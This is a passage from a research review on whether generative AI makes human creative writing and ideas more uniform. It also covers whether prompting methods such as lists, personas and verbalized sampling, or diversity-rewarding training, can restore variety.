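In the best-known early experiment on this question, some people could get story ideas from a model, but everyone wrote their own story. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Of these, 95 wrote unaided, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. In the first AI group, 82 people asked for at least one idea, as did 93 in the second. A separate panel of 600 people rated the stories for novelty and usefulness without knowing which writers had access to AI. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book.

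Access to one model-generated idea raised the stories' novelty ratings by 5.4 percent and their usefulness ratings by 3.7 percent. Access to five raised them by 8.1 and 9.0 percent. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand gained the most, while high scorers gained little. With five ideas, the low scorers' stories were rated about as highly as those of the high scorers.

Doshi and Hauser measured each story's similarity to the centroid of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score rose by 0.87 points with one model idea and 0.72 points with up to five. They also report these increases as 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided stories. That range depends entirely on the most and least typical stories, so the percentages are a poor basis for comparison with other studies. The rise in points is small, but such scores can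 change little even when a pool's ideas change a lot, as in the invented example of ten metaphors.

The writers also stayed close to the ideas they received. Stories in the AI groups were about 5 percent more similar to a GPT-4 idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen GPT-4 idea on the same topic.

Doshi and Hauser liken the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that harms the group. Their data support the individual benefit, since using AI improved a writer's ratings. Whether the group is harmed depends on how much variety is worth. Readers who care mostly about the quality of the few stories they read could be better off with better but less varied stories, and the experiment did not measure how readers would weigh quality against variety. The incentive to use AI may also be weaker than the ratings suggest, because writers rated their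 own stories no higher when they had access to it.

### Two pooled estimates

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies in a meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, and found that using AI made people's work slightly more alike, a statistically significant effect. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a difference of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted text is more similar to the rest of its group than about 63 percent of unaided texts are to theirs.

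*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found a much larger effect, a fall in diversity of 0.86 standard deviations. The same conversion gives about 81 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33 standard deviations, so the true average could be close to the smaller estimate.

Holzner and colleagues' larger figure comes from only six comparisons in four studies, and two of the six are from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. One of the four studies compares stories by people with stories by 60 models, so it does not test what happens when people use a model. This probably gives a larger effect, because no one edits or rejects what the models write. When Holzner and colleagues dropped the most extreme comparison, their estimate fell to 0.66. The choice of tasks probably explains some of the remaining gap. De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate is the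 better guide because it uses far more evidence.

The size of the effect varies by task, however. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more convergence when a task limited what counted as an answer. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people generated ideas to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This may be because people rely more on the model's suggestions when an answer has to meet specific requirements.

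Researchers can also disagree about a model's effect on variety after its effect on quality seems clear, because ratings of individual ideas do not measure how much the ideas differ from one another. Lee and Chung ran experiments in which 1,701 people generated ideas, some of them with ChatGPT. Holzner and colleagues took six comparisons of creative performance from that work and none of diversity. In a 2025 exchange in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Meincke and colleagues argued that ChatGPT had made the ideas in those experiments less varied, and Lee and Chung published a reply.

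### Ideas, drafts and revisions

A model can supply the idea, the wording or a later revision, and each may affect variety differently. Dong and Yakura tested two of these. Their 644 participants each wrote metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class, and explained why each metaphor fit. One group worked alone. A second received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o and could adopt, adapt or ignore them. A third wrote its own metaphors first, and GPT-4o then suggested five explanations for each.

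The AI-supplied metaphors were less varied than the unaided group's, with average similarity to the centroid 0.036 higher. The third group's metaphors stayed about as varied as unaided ones, but that group had written them before the model suggested anything, so the model had little opportunity to make them more alike. The result shows the advantage of having people come up with ideas first, but it does not show that ideas survive when someone gives a model a full draft and asks for a better one. When the measured text included the explanations, the third group's writing did not differ significantly in variety from the second group's.

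Non-native English writers produced more varied work than native writers by 0.024 without AI and by 0.006 with AI ideas, and the second difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Dong and Yakura interpret this as the loss of an advantage, but the change from 0.024 to 0.006 was not significant ($p=0.28$). The most varied AI-assisted metaphors came from non-native writers who worked with the model in their own language and submitted a translation. This result is suggestive at most, because only 84 people chose to work this way and they may have differed from the others in other respects.

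Dong and Yakura also found a conflict between individual and collective interests. A panel of 351 people rated the metaphors on scales from 0 to 100. AI-supplied metaphors raised ratings for fit and explanation by three to four points for both native and non-native writers, but raised ratings for novelty and surprise, by about five points, only for native writers. When the model supplied only explanations, native writers gained about three points on each measure and non-native writers had no detectable gain. Non-native writers, who contributed the most variety, therefore had the least to gain from using their own ideas. Even so, the pool written with AI ideas was more varied than any pool from models that imitated the same participants.

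In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), Li, Hu and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement by putting a person into a writing process that AI otherwise carried out. This is a different team from the one that compared story endings. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, with each stage receiving the previous stage's output. The researchers ran 24 of these chains per condition, six for each of four prompts, and 333 people took part. The AI stages used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, at a temperature of 0.5, which probably makes it somewhat more repetitive than the default of 1.

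Their diversity score is one minus the average similarity to other stories for the same prompt. The table gives the score of the final version for the mixed chains.

| Stages done by people | Diversity |
|---|---|
| All | 0.53 |
| Both revisions | 0.40 |
| Plan | 0.36 |
| Draft | 0.28 |
| Both reviews | 0.21 |
| None | 0.19 |

When a human wrote the plan and AI did everything afterward, the stories recovered roughly half of the gap in variety between all-AI and all-human chains. Human reviews recovered almost none of it, apparently because the AI reviser did not act on most of the feedback. Human plans and human drafts led to equally varied first drafts, but over two rounds of AI revision, the stories with human drafts lost about twice as much diversity as those with human plans (0.076 against 0.04).

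The way people and AI revise may explain some of these differences. In the unmixed chains, about 44 percent of the AI's coded changes were paraphrases, while people more often removed or transformed parts of the plot. Two of the all-AI chains had the same story, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. The revisions kept that plot and mainly changed its wording and background.

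Human revision restored the most variety, but it took two contributions per chain, while planning took one. It may also have lowered quality. The final stories averaged 4.54 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 5.10 for all-AI chains and 4.35 for all-human ones. The difference from all-AI chains was not statistically significant, but with so few chains, the study could easily have missed a real drop.

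### Editing and rewards for originality

Both of those experiments fixed the model's role in advance. People who use a chat assistant normally decide when to ask for ideas, a draft or an edit. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, gave participants that freedom in two trials with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use the model, and the other half wrote alone.

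Most people with access to the model asked it for a complete draft at least once (91 percent for stories and 83 percent for pitches). The model's first drafts were on average 43 percent more similar to one another, as measured by embeddings, than the texts people submitted. Editing and further prompting therefore removed much of this similarity, but the submitted texts were still significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons.

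In the story trial, everyone had up to five minutes to outline a story before anyone could use the model. The AI-assisted stories were still less varied than unaided ones by most embedding measures, so having an idea first did not appear to be enough to preserve variety. A full draft from the model may have replaced what people had planned, or the model may have changed mainly how they told the story. The measures cannot fully separate these explanations because embeddings register both content and style. Repeated word sequences were no more common in the final AI-assisted stories than in unaided ones, so measures of wording alone would have missed the remaining similarity.

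Jo and Raghavan also varied what participants were paid for. Half could win a bonus for being among the most original, and the other half could earn one for meeting a standard of technical quality. Among people who used the model for pitches, rewarding originality increased variety on six of seven embedding measures. The effects for stories were mostly in the same direction but were not significant. The reward did not bring AI users up to the variety of people writing alone in either trial. Only the originality bonus was competitive, so competition itself may have caused some of the difference.

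People rewarded for originality kept using the model but copied less of its text. In the pitch trial, the median share of three-word sequences traceable to the model was 67 percent among people rewarded for originality and 87 percent among those rewarded for quality. Stories by writers who copied little were about as varied as stories written without AI. But these writers chose how much to copy, and they may have been the ones with the strongest ideas of their own. Participants with more experience of AI tools copied more, so familiarity alone does not seem to keep writing varied.

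### Two assistants with different jobs

Another way to vary what people see is to give them more than one assistant. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) compared essay writers who had no assistant, one assistant, or two assistants with different jobs. For an argumentative essay, for example, one of the pair raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The single assistant was either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and the pair was one of each. The assistants mainly gave brief comments on the writing. The analysis covered 247 people, who each wrote two essays.

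The researchers had a model extract the main points of each essay and then measured how similar the points were across writers. The average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The rise with one assistant was significant ($p=0.033$), but the difference between one assistant and two was not ($p=0.065$). The experiment suggests, but does not establish, that a second assistant helps preserve variety.

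If two assistants do help, the reason might be that they have different jobs rather than different developers. The studies of multiple models found that models from different companies often give similar answers, whereas a request for counterarguments and a request for better evidence lead a writer to make different changes. The experiment had no pair of assistants with the same job, so it can't separate these explanations. More of the people who used two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused.

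### Writing style outside the laboratory

Experiments can show that a model changes what people write, but not how much everyday writing has changed. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. Their two designs support different conclusions.

The first follows writing over time. The researchers collected 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the site Patch and 80,238 abstracts of computer-science preprints. The texts date from January 2018 to November 2024, except for the news articles, which end in November 2023. The researchers gave each text a score for the complexity of its writing and calculated how much the scores varied each month. They then fitted a model of the form

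$$V_t=\beta_0+\beta_1t+\beta_2\,\text{onset}_t+\beta_3\,\text{post}_t+e_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the variance at time $t$ and $\beta_1$ is the trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The onset term switches from 0 to 1 at the release, so $\beta_2$ measures a sudden jump. The post term counts the time since the release, so $\beta_3$ measures a change in the trend. The remaining error is $e_t$.

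Sourati and colleagues also used a detector called Binoculars to estimate the share of AI-written texts each month. They used a Granger causality test to check whether this share helped predict later variance better than past variance alone.

| Texts | Trend before release | Jump at release | Trend after release | AI share predicts variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstracts | Falling | None detected | Steeper fall | Yes |
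| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Turned downward | Yes |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Fall | Turned downward | No |

Variance fell after the release in all three collections, as one would expect if AI were making styles more alike. The evidence that AI caused the fall is weaker, because the study had no comparison group of writers who could not use AI. Anything else that changed after 2022 could have contributed, such as who posts on Reddit or which subjects researchers write about. The variance of preprint abstracts was already falling before the release, and the variance of news articles dropped suddenly at the release, before many reporters could have started using the tool.

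A Granger causality test shows only that one series helps to forecast another. The Reddit test used the previous 20 months of both series, so it estimated about 40 coefficients from about 60 usable months. A model with so many coefficients can easily fit chance patterns. The two series may also be linked by construction, because Binoculars flags text that a language model can easily predict, and predictability probably depends in part on complexity. If people began to write more plainly for some reason other than using a model, the detector might flag more of their texts while the variance fell.

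Even if AI did cause the decline, it could have done so in two ways. People who write with AI may have begun to write more alike, or some accounts may have begun to post text written entirely by a model. Both would make the available text more uniform, but only the first is convergence across users. Binoculars is better at recognizing text written entirely by a model.

The second design gives stronger evidence of cause, and the widely quoted reduction of 21 to 50 percent comes from it, not from the change over time. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 preprint abstracts written before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish or rephrase them. They compared the variance in complexity before and after. The variance fell significantly in most cases. When Llama rephrased the Reddit stories, it fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045. But when Llama corrected the grammar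 of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, though not significantly.

Changes in authors or topics cannot explain the result, because the same texts appear on both sides of the comparison. But the test used three old models, and it shows what would happen if people accepted every rewrite, since no author was there to reject or revise the new version. In Jo and Raghavan's story trial, editing removed the measurable excess similarity in wording, so the effect on real writers could be much smaller.

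Texts can also vary less in complexity and still express a wide variety of ideas. In the rewriting tests, 87 percent of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their originals, so the models mostly kept the content while making the style more uniform.

### After people stop using AI

People who have used AI may continue to produce more similar work when they later write without it. De Rooij and Biskjaer looked at the few studies that gave participants a new creative task after they had used AI. According to Dolan, these participants' later work was also more alike than the work of people who had not used AI. The researchers compare this with fixation, a well-known effect in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything different.

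This evidence is preliminary and comes from a small number of studies. An effect that carries over to the next task may fade within days, and none of the experiments described here followed people over months of ordinary use, which would be needed to show a lasting change in how they write.

### Recent human text as training data

Changes in what people write could also affect future models, because developers train them partly on text from the web. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that as new models train on the output of earlier ones, rare words and expressions could become even rarer or disappear. Sourati and colleagues predict a similar feedback loop as text written with AI help accumulates online. They also suggest that people who never use AI may pick up its style from what they read.

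The effect on rare ideas depends on how many people still come up with their own. Suppose 1 percent of unaided writers would choose a particular idea, 40 percent of all writers take their idea from a model, and the model never suggests this one. The idea's share falls from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. It stays there through later generations of models if the other 60 percent continue as before, but falls further if more people rely on models or if unaided writers begin to copy what they read.

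Whether people who write with a model become more alike matters for an imitator, a model used to produce what a person might plausibly write or do. An imitator that reproduced recent text perfectly would also reproduce any narrowing in it. Comparing its output with human text from the same period would not reveal the narrowing, because the human text would have narrowed too.

Recent text may also contain weaker cues about who wrote it. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to infer traits such as age, personality and political party from people's writing. When they applied the classifiers to versions rewritten by models, the average accuracy score fell by about six points out of 100. The classifiers had learned only from the original style, which may explain some of the drop. But if the cues do weaken, an imitator will find it harder to learn how different kinds of people write.

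Researchers now have trouble collecting unaided human writing, even in experiments designed to do so. Li and colleagues removed 40 of 467 stories, some because participants admitted using AI or because the text appeared without any typing. They removed others, about a dragon and a world without pain, because several people in separate chains had submitted them and the researchers suspected they came from an outside source. Kumar and colleagues could use essays from only 247 of the 419 people they recruited, and they suspect that automated respondents were the main reason.

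No one knows how much this has narrowed the data available to developers. None of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained on human text from before and after 2022 to see whether the later text led to less varied output. Developers can still use the older text, which limits the damage for subjects that have changed little. But the only human text about events, technologies and social situations that arose later comes from a period when many people were already writing with AI.

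## Whether prompts, sampling or training can restore the variety

A model that nearly always compares time to a river may be unable to write other metaphors for time, or it may write them only rarely by default. A user can get the rare ones by changing the request, but metaphors the model cannot produce have to come from new training or from a person.

Every attempt to increase variety helps show which explanation is right, but successes are more informative than failures. If a new prompt brings out the missing ideas, the model could produce them all along, whereas a failure leaves open the possibility that another prompt would work. A success shows less when the prompt supplies new material. A model that compares time to a glacier after reading about glaciers can use a suggestion, but might never have thought of glaciers without it.

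### Simulated writers and higher temperatures

Dong and Yakura tried to replace all 644 of their writers with simulated ones. They turned each person's age, gender, ethnicity, native language, education, income, politics and experience with AI into a persona. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b then each wrote one metaphor per persona for each of the same four experiences. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including the one people wrote with AI-supplied ideas. Claude came closest, with 75.3 percent of the diversity of the metaphors people wrote unaided.

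The researchers in the metaphor study then had the simulated non-native speakers write in their native languages and translate the result. This made all three models' pools more varied, but still less varied than the pool from people using AI ideas. The most varied model pool had a similarity to the centroid of 0.528, compared with 0.457 for those people. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) also found that variety increased when answers were pooled from a model reasoning in different languages.

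Raising the temperature from 0.5 to as high as 2.0 also increased variety, up to a point. Similarity to the centroid leveled off at about 0.50, which was 0.04 above the least varied human pool. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 fell below that level, and 14.3 percent of its words were gibberish. Claude's temperature could not go above 1.0, so the plateau applies to the two models that started out less varied.

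Raising the temperature is a poor way to get new ideas because it affects every token. Suppose that when a model chooses the word for its metaphor, "river" has a probability of 99 percent, "thief" has almost all of the remaining 1 percent, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share a probability of one in ten million. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "thief" rises to about 9 percent, but the probability of nonsense rises to about 6 percent. The model chooses the metaphor only once, but nonsense can appear at every later token too. If the risk is similar at each token, about seven in ten 20-token metaphors will contain at least one nonsensical token.

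One way around this problem is to add randomness to the choice of idea but not to the wording of the full answer. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes an existing method in which a model writes a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, then turns it into a full answer at the default temperature.

Thennal D K and Hatzel tested temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 on three post-training stages of a small OLMo model. As the temperature rose, self-similarity fell from 99.2 to 76.9 percent for the stage trained only on example answers, but barely changed for the stages with preference training. Higher temperatures did not make the first stage's stories much more like human ones. Varying top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, had no consistent effect. These results suggest that preference training leaves too little probability on other stories for ordinary temperatures to produce them, but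 they do not rule out that a different prompt could.

### Lists and separate sessions

Terwiesch and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on product ideas for students. They measured diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of ideas.

| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four vendors, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
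| GPT-4o solving problems taken from students' ideas | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o drafting ideas, then making them bolder and more different | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, plain lists | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o making each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

The largest difference between two plain requests is between listing many ideas in a session and asking for one idea per session. In both cases the model is the same and the prompt contains no outside ideas. With separate sessions, the probability of getting a particular set of ideas $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the prompt $x$ is

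$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid x)$$

For a list, it is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

In separate sessions, every idea is the model's first, so the same likely idea can keep recurring. In a list, the earlier ideas are in the context, so after proposing a desk organizer the model can move on to something else. GPT-4o could therefore produce varied ideas, but the default request for a single idea seldom elicited them.

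The score of 0.679 comes from 100 ideas that the researchers drew at random from 2,000, generated in 20 sessions of 100 ideas each. Only about 5 percent of the pairs they compared therefore came from the same list. The sessions could still have resembled one another closely. If all 20 had produced the same list of 100 different ideas, a random draw of 100 would contain about 64 different ones. Lists raise the score because they go beyond each session's opening idea, even if every session goes through much the same ideas. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that separate sessions on fitness products began with similar ideas.

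At a temperature of 0, where the model picks the most likely token each time, GPT-4o's lists still scored 0.618. Raising the temperature to 1 added 0.061, much less than the 0.227 gained by asking for lists instead of single ideas.

Pooling four vendors' models produced a score statistically indistinguishable from the students'. Three of the four scored almost as high on their own, with GPT-4 Turbo at 0.756 and Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 at 0.752. Pooling added only 0.007 to the best model's score but 0.081 to that of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which scored 0.682. The main advantage of pooling is that a company doesn't have to know in advance which model has a narrow range of ideas. All of the ideas came from long lists, so the result does not imply that four models would match people if each gave only its first idea.

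### Personas that nearly close the gap

Random personas brought GPT-4o to 98 percent of the students' diversity, whereas Dong and Yakura's best simulation reached 75.3 percent of their writers' diversity. Part of this difference comes from how diversity was measured. Dong and Yakura used similarity to the centroid, which in a large pool is roughly the square root of the average pairwise similarity. On the pairwise scale, their result would be about 83 percent, still well short of 98.

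The number of answers per persona probably explains much of the rest. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o list 100 ideas for each of 20 personas. Asking for lists instead of single ideas raised diversity from 0.452 to 0.679 without personas, and adding personas raised it by another 0.078, so about three-quarters of the total gain came from the lists. Deng and colleagues' successful test with fitness products also combined personas with lists. Dong and Yakura asked each persona for only one metaphor per experience, so their simulation did not benefit from listing.

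The personas differed in content as well. A nursing student who works night shifts has particular problems that a product could solve. Age, income and political orientation are much less relevant to what a boring class felt like. Terwiesch and colleagues' other tests support the explanation that personas help when they differ in ways relevant to the task. Adding Shakespeare sonnets, as random text unrelated to the task, raised diversity by just 0.007. Nearly identical personas, all first-year business students, scored 0.691, hardly better than no persona.

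The two groups of people may also have set different standards for variety. The human ideas in Terwiesch and colleagues' study came from 50 MBA students in one course, while Dong and Yakura's writers included native speakers of 34 languages other than English. A group with more varied backgrounds may be harder for a model to match. The age of the models probably doesn't explain the different results, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much newer than GPT-4o.

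Dong and Yakura call the shortfall a structural constraint that better prompting might not remove. Their experiment is too narrow to establish this because they did not ask for lists or try personas with task-relevant experiences. A more direct test would have each of their personas list 20 metaphors and then pick one at random. If the resulting pool were still much less varied than the human one, the case for a structural limit would be stronger.

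Even the product personas didn't quite match people, trailing by a statistically significant 0.029 in a follow-up that used all 200 student ideas. Stranger personas, including a Mars colonist and a sentient cloud, did not help, scoring 0.724 compared with 0.750 for the varied students. The best design constraints were extreme but physically possible, such as a product that has to fit inside a walnut shell, and scored 0.761. Surreal constraints, such as a product that runs on happiness, scored 0.739. The more eccentric prompts produced ideas less like the students', but those ideas still clustered.

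GPT-4o can produce nearly as wide a range of products as the students when someone supplies varied starting points, whether these are personas and constraints or problems taken from students' ideas. In the latter case, people had already found 100 different needs. The plain lists are therefore better evidence of what the model could come up with by itself.

### Asking for something unusual

A simpler approach is to ask for originality. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, with the same 15 models and 12 topics as their main experiment. One just added the word "creative". Another described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else.

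All five rewordings increased variety by most embedding measures, and the poet prompt had the largest effect. It raised the effective rank of all the models' answers together from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank applies the entropy formula to the directions in which a pool's embeddings spread out. The poet prompt also produced the shortest answers, so longer answers do not explain the increase. The change was smaller and less certain when measured with labels based on the text of each answer.

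| Measure | Plain prompt | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, share of classifiable answers | 48% | 34 to 35% |
| Most common idea, share of all answers | 39% | 18 to 20% |
| Answers without a classifiable idea | 20% | 39 to 45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.97 to 3.99 |

The most common idea became less frequent, so the models could write less of it when asked. But the rise in the effective number of ideas was far from statistically significant ($p\geq0.39$), though with only 12 topics, the test could easily have missed a modest increase. If the unclassifiable answers contain unfamiliar ideas that the labeler failed to recognize, the true number of ideas rose by more. If they are merely vague, the higher embedding scores partly reflect unusual wording. The researchers did not measure the quality of the new metaphors.

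The rewordings also increased the variety within each model's answers more than the differences between models. On one of the three embedding measures, the models' average answers did not move apart at all. Asking for originality may therefore be more useful for sampling one model many times than for getting different answers from several models.

Repeatedly asking for bolder ideas can reduce variety. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o make each of 100 ideas bolder, then bolder again, diversity fell to 0.575, below that of plain lists. Many of the revised products now had a scent. GPT-4o revised the ideas one by one, so it applied the same notion of boldness to each. Telling the model to make each idea different from the others in a list avoids this problem because it gives the model specific ideas to differ from.

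For stories, even telling models to differ from earlier outputs did little to restore variety. Thennal D K and Hatzel had several models take turns writing stories for the same prompt. Each model received all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and had to write one as different from them as possible. Each model's stories became less similar to one another, but they were still usually closer to one another than to other models' stories, and they remained much closer to model stories than to human ones.

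This is the best evidence here of a limit that prompts do not easily overcome, but the method can hide an improvement. The judge only decided which of two stories was closer to a third. If the models' stories all moved further apart but stayed closer to each other than to the human ones, the results would look the same. The experiment therefore shows that the models did not start to write like the human authors, but it doesn't measure how much their range increased. The judge was also a small trained model, which agreed with people 77 percent of the time.

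### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the similarity of the answers a model gives when asked for one rather than a list partly to a preference for typical text among the people whose ratings guide post-training. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the answer to which a pretrained model assigned the higher probability tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of this preference and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to the pretrained model. Among equally good answers, ideal training gives
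$$P_{\text{assistant}}(y)\propto P_{\text{pretrained}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$
If $\alpha=\beta$, this sharpens the choice among whole answers as much as a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the choice among tokens. Less typical answers become rarer but do not disappear. The evidence for the preference comes from ratings of helpfulness, not creative writing, and the more probable answers may also have been clearer in ways that a correctness rating misses.

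Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from a 70-billion-parameter model at different stages of post-training. The pretrained model scored 45.4 percent. When asked directly for one poem, the model scored 20.8 percent after training on example answers and 10.8 percent after training on preferences. Their own prompting method kept the score at about 30 percent, two-thirds of the pretrained level, so much of the lost variety was still available. A pretrained model is not a substitute for a human reference, however, because in Li and colleagues' study of story endings, the pretrained model varied far more in style than people did.

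Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, extends an ordinary list by asking the model to state probabilities:

1. The user asks for five answers, each with an estimated probability, and tells the model to sample at random from everything it might say. A stricter version allows only answers with a probability below 0.10.
2. The model writes all five in one response, so it has access to the earlier answers while writing the later ones.
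3. Software repeats the request if the user needs a larger pool. Thirty stories take six requests.
4. If the user needs only one answer, software can draw one of the five, either with equal chances or according to the stated probabilities.

The researchers argue that the most typical response to a request for a joke is the most typical joke, but that asking for a distribution of jokes typically produces a range of them. In one example, they asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Three direct requests all produced stories about a woman named Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a childhood friend, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses during a dance.

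Verbalized sampling increased embedding diversity across poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct requests. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

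For jokes, asking for a list of answers produced nearly all of the improvement. For poems and stories, most of the improvement came only when the researchers also asked for probabilities. The basic method somewhat lowered quality, as scored by a model, but less so for larger models. A version that had the model reason before listing its answers improved both variety and quality in the larger models.

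Later tests cast doubt on whether the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared lists with and without probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. Allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o named 92.8 percent of the correct ones with a plain list and 87.2 percent when it also had to give probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 percent. The probabilities may still help with creative writing, since a request for a poem has no fixed set of correct answers, but the list seems to be the more reliable part of the method.

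If a model can describe the right distribution but can't sample from it, software can also use the stated probabilities to draw samples with a random number generator. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports one task in which a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs, far from the intended distribution.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this method on conversations in which one person persuades another to donate to charity. The model played the potential donor and proposed several replies at each turn, and software picked one. The simulated donations matched the distribution of real donations more closely than those produced with direct prompts. GPT-4.1 with this method did about as well as a small model trained on the human conversations. This is one of the study's few comparisons with people. For creative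 writing, the researchers compared the method only with other prompts and a pretrained model, so the gains do not show how much of the gap with human writers the method closes.

### Training that rewards variety

Developers can also train a model to give more varied answers by default. They have the model write a group of answers to each prompt, then reward each answer both for its quality and for how much it differs from the rest of the group.

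*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) combines a reward for quality with one for differences in meaning. On five benchmarks of instruction following and creative writing, models trained this way produced better and more novel answers than models trained for quality alone, so training for variety does not have to lower quality. This comparison did not include people.

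A reward for diversity should not favor answers that differ only because they are bad. If it added quality and diversity scores together, a strange but useless answer could score as highly as a good, ordinary one. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore gives credit for diversity only to answers above a quality threshold that varies by prompt. It also deducts points for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting, which a model could otherwise use to make its answers look different. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* likewise treats quality as a minimum requirement and diversity as the main goal. It first pretrains the model further to improve its creative writing, so any new variety could come from the added text as well as from the reward.

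Another option is to train on human answers to the kind of question the model will face. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, did this with three large opinion surveys and four small models. They compared the chance that two model answers match with the chance that two human answers match:

$$R=\frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Here $q(a)$ is the model's probability of answer $a$ and $p(a)$ is the share of people who give it. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers match each other as often as people's do, and a ratio of 2 means they match twice as often. Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After roughly 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. The ratio for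 the model that started closest to that level rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

The researchers got a similar result with computer programs. Two of the four models began with more varied solutions than people, and training on human solutions moved all four toward the human level. Training on human examples can therefore correct too much variety as well as too little.

These results are less informative about stories. A survey offers a fixed set of answers, so the model only has to learn how often to choose each one, not how to invent them. A ratio of 1 also does not mean the model gives the same answers as people.

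Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's and people's chances of a match differ by at most $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much worse the model predicts human answers than a perfect predictor would. If $D$ is 0.01, the chances can differ by at most 10 percentage points. But $D$ adds up over the words of a text, so an average of 0.01 per word gives 2.5 for a 250-word story. The bound then exceeds 1, the largest difference possible, and rules out nothing. A model could therefore predict each word of human fiction very well and still differ from people in how varied its stories are.

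### Prompting or training as the remedy

*Artificial Hivemind* tested min-p, a sampling method that drops tokens whose probability is too far below that of the most likely token. Most answers to the same prompt remained very similar. The paper concluded that developers need to address the problem in training, so that users don't have to intervene.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, is weak evidence that prompts or other methods would fail, and that *Artificial Hivemind* tested no training method that might do better. They also reanalyzed human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found no sign that min-p increases variety. These objections are convincing against the claim that only training can help, and the gains from lists, personas and verbalized sampling also count against it.

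A more modest argument for training is that most people will never write a special prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that a provider can reword requests automatically. Even when a user wants only one idea, the provider could have the model write a list and show the user one idea from it at random. Different users would then receive ideas from different places in the list instead of the same opening idea. Terwiesch and colleagues' results suggest that this could increase variety substantially, since the two ideas in nearly every pair in their list-based pool came from different sessions.

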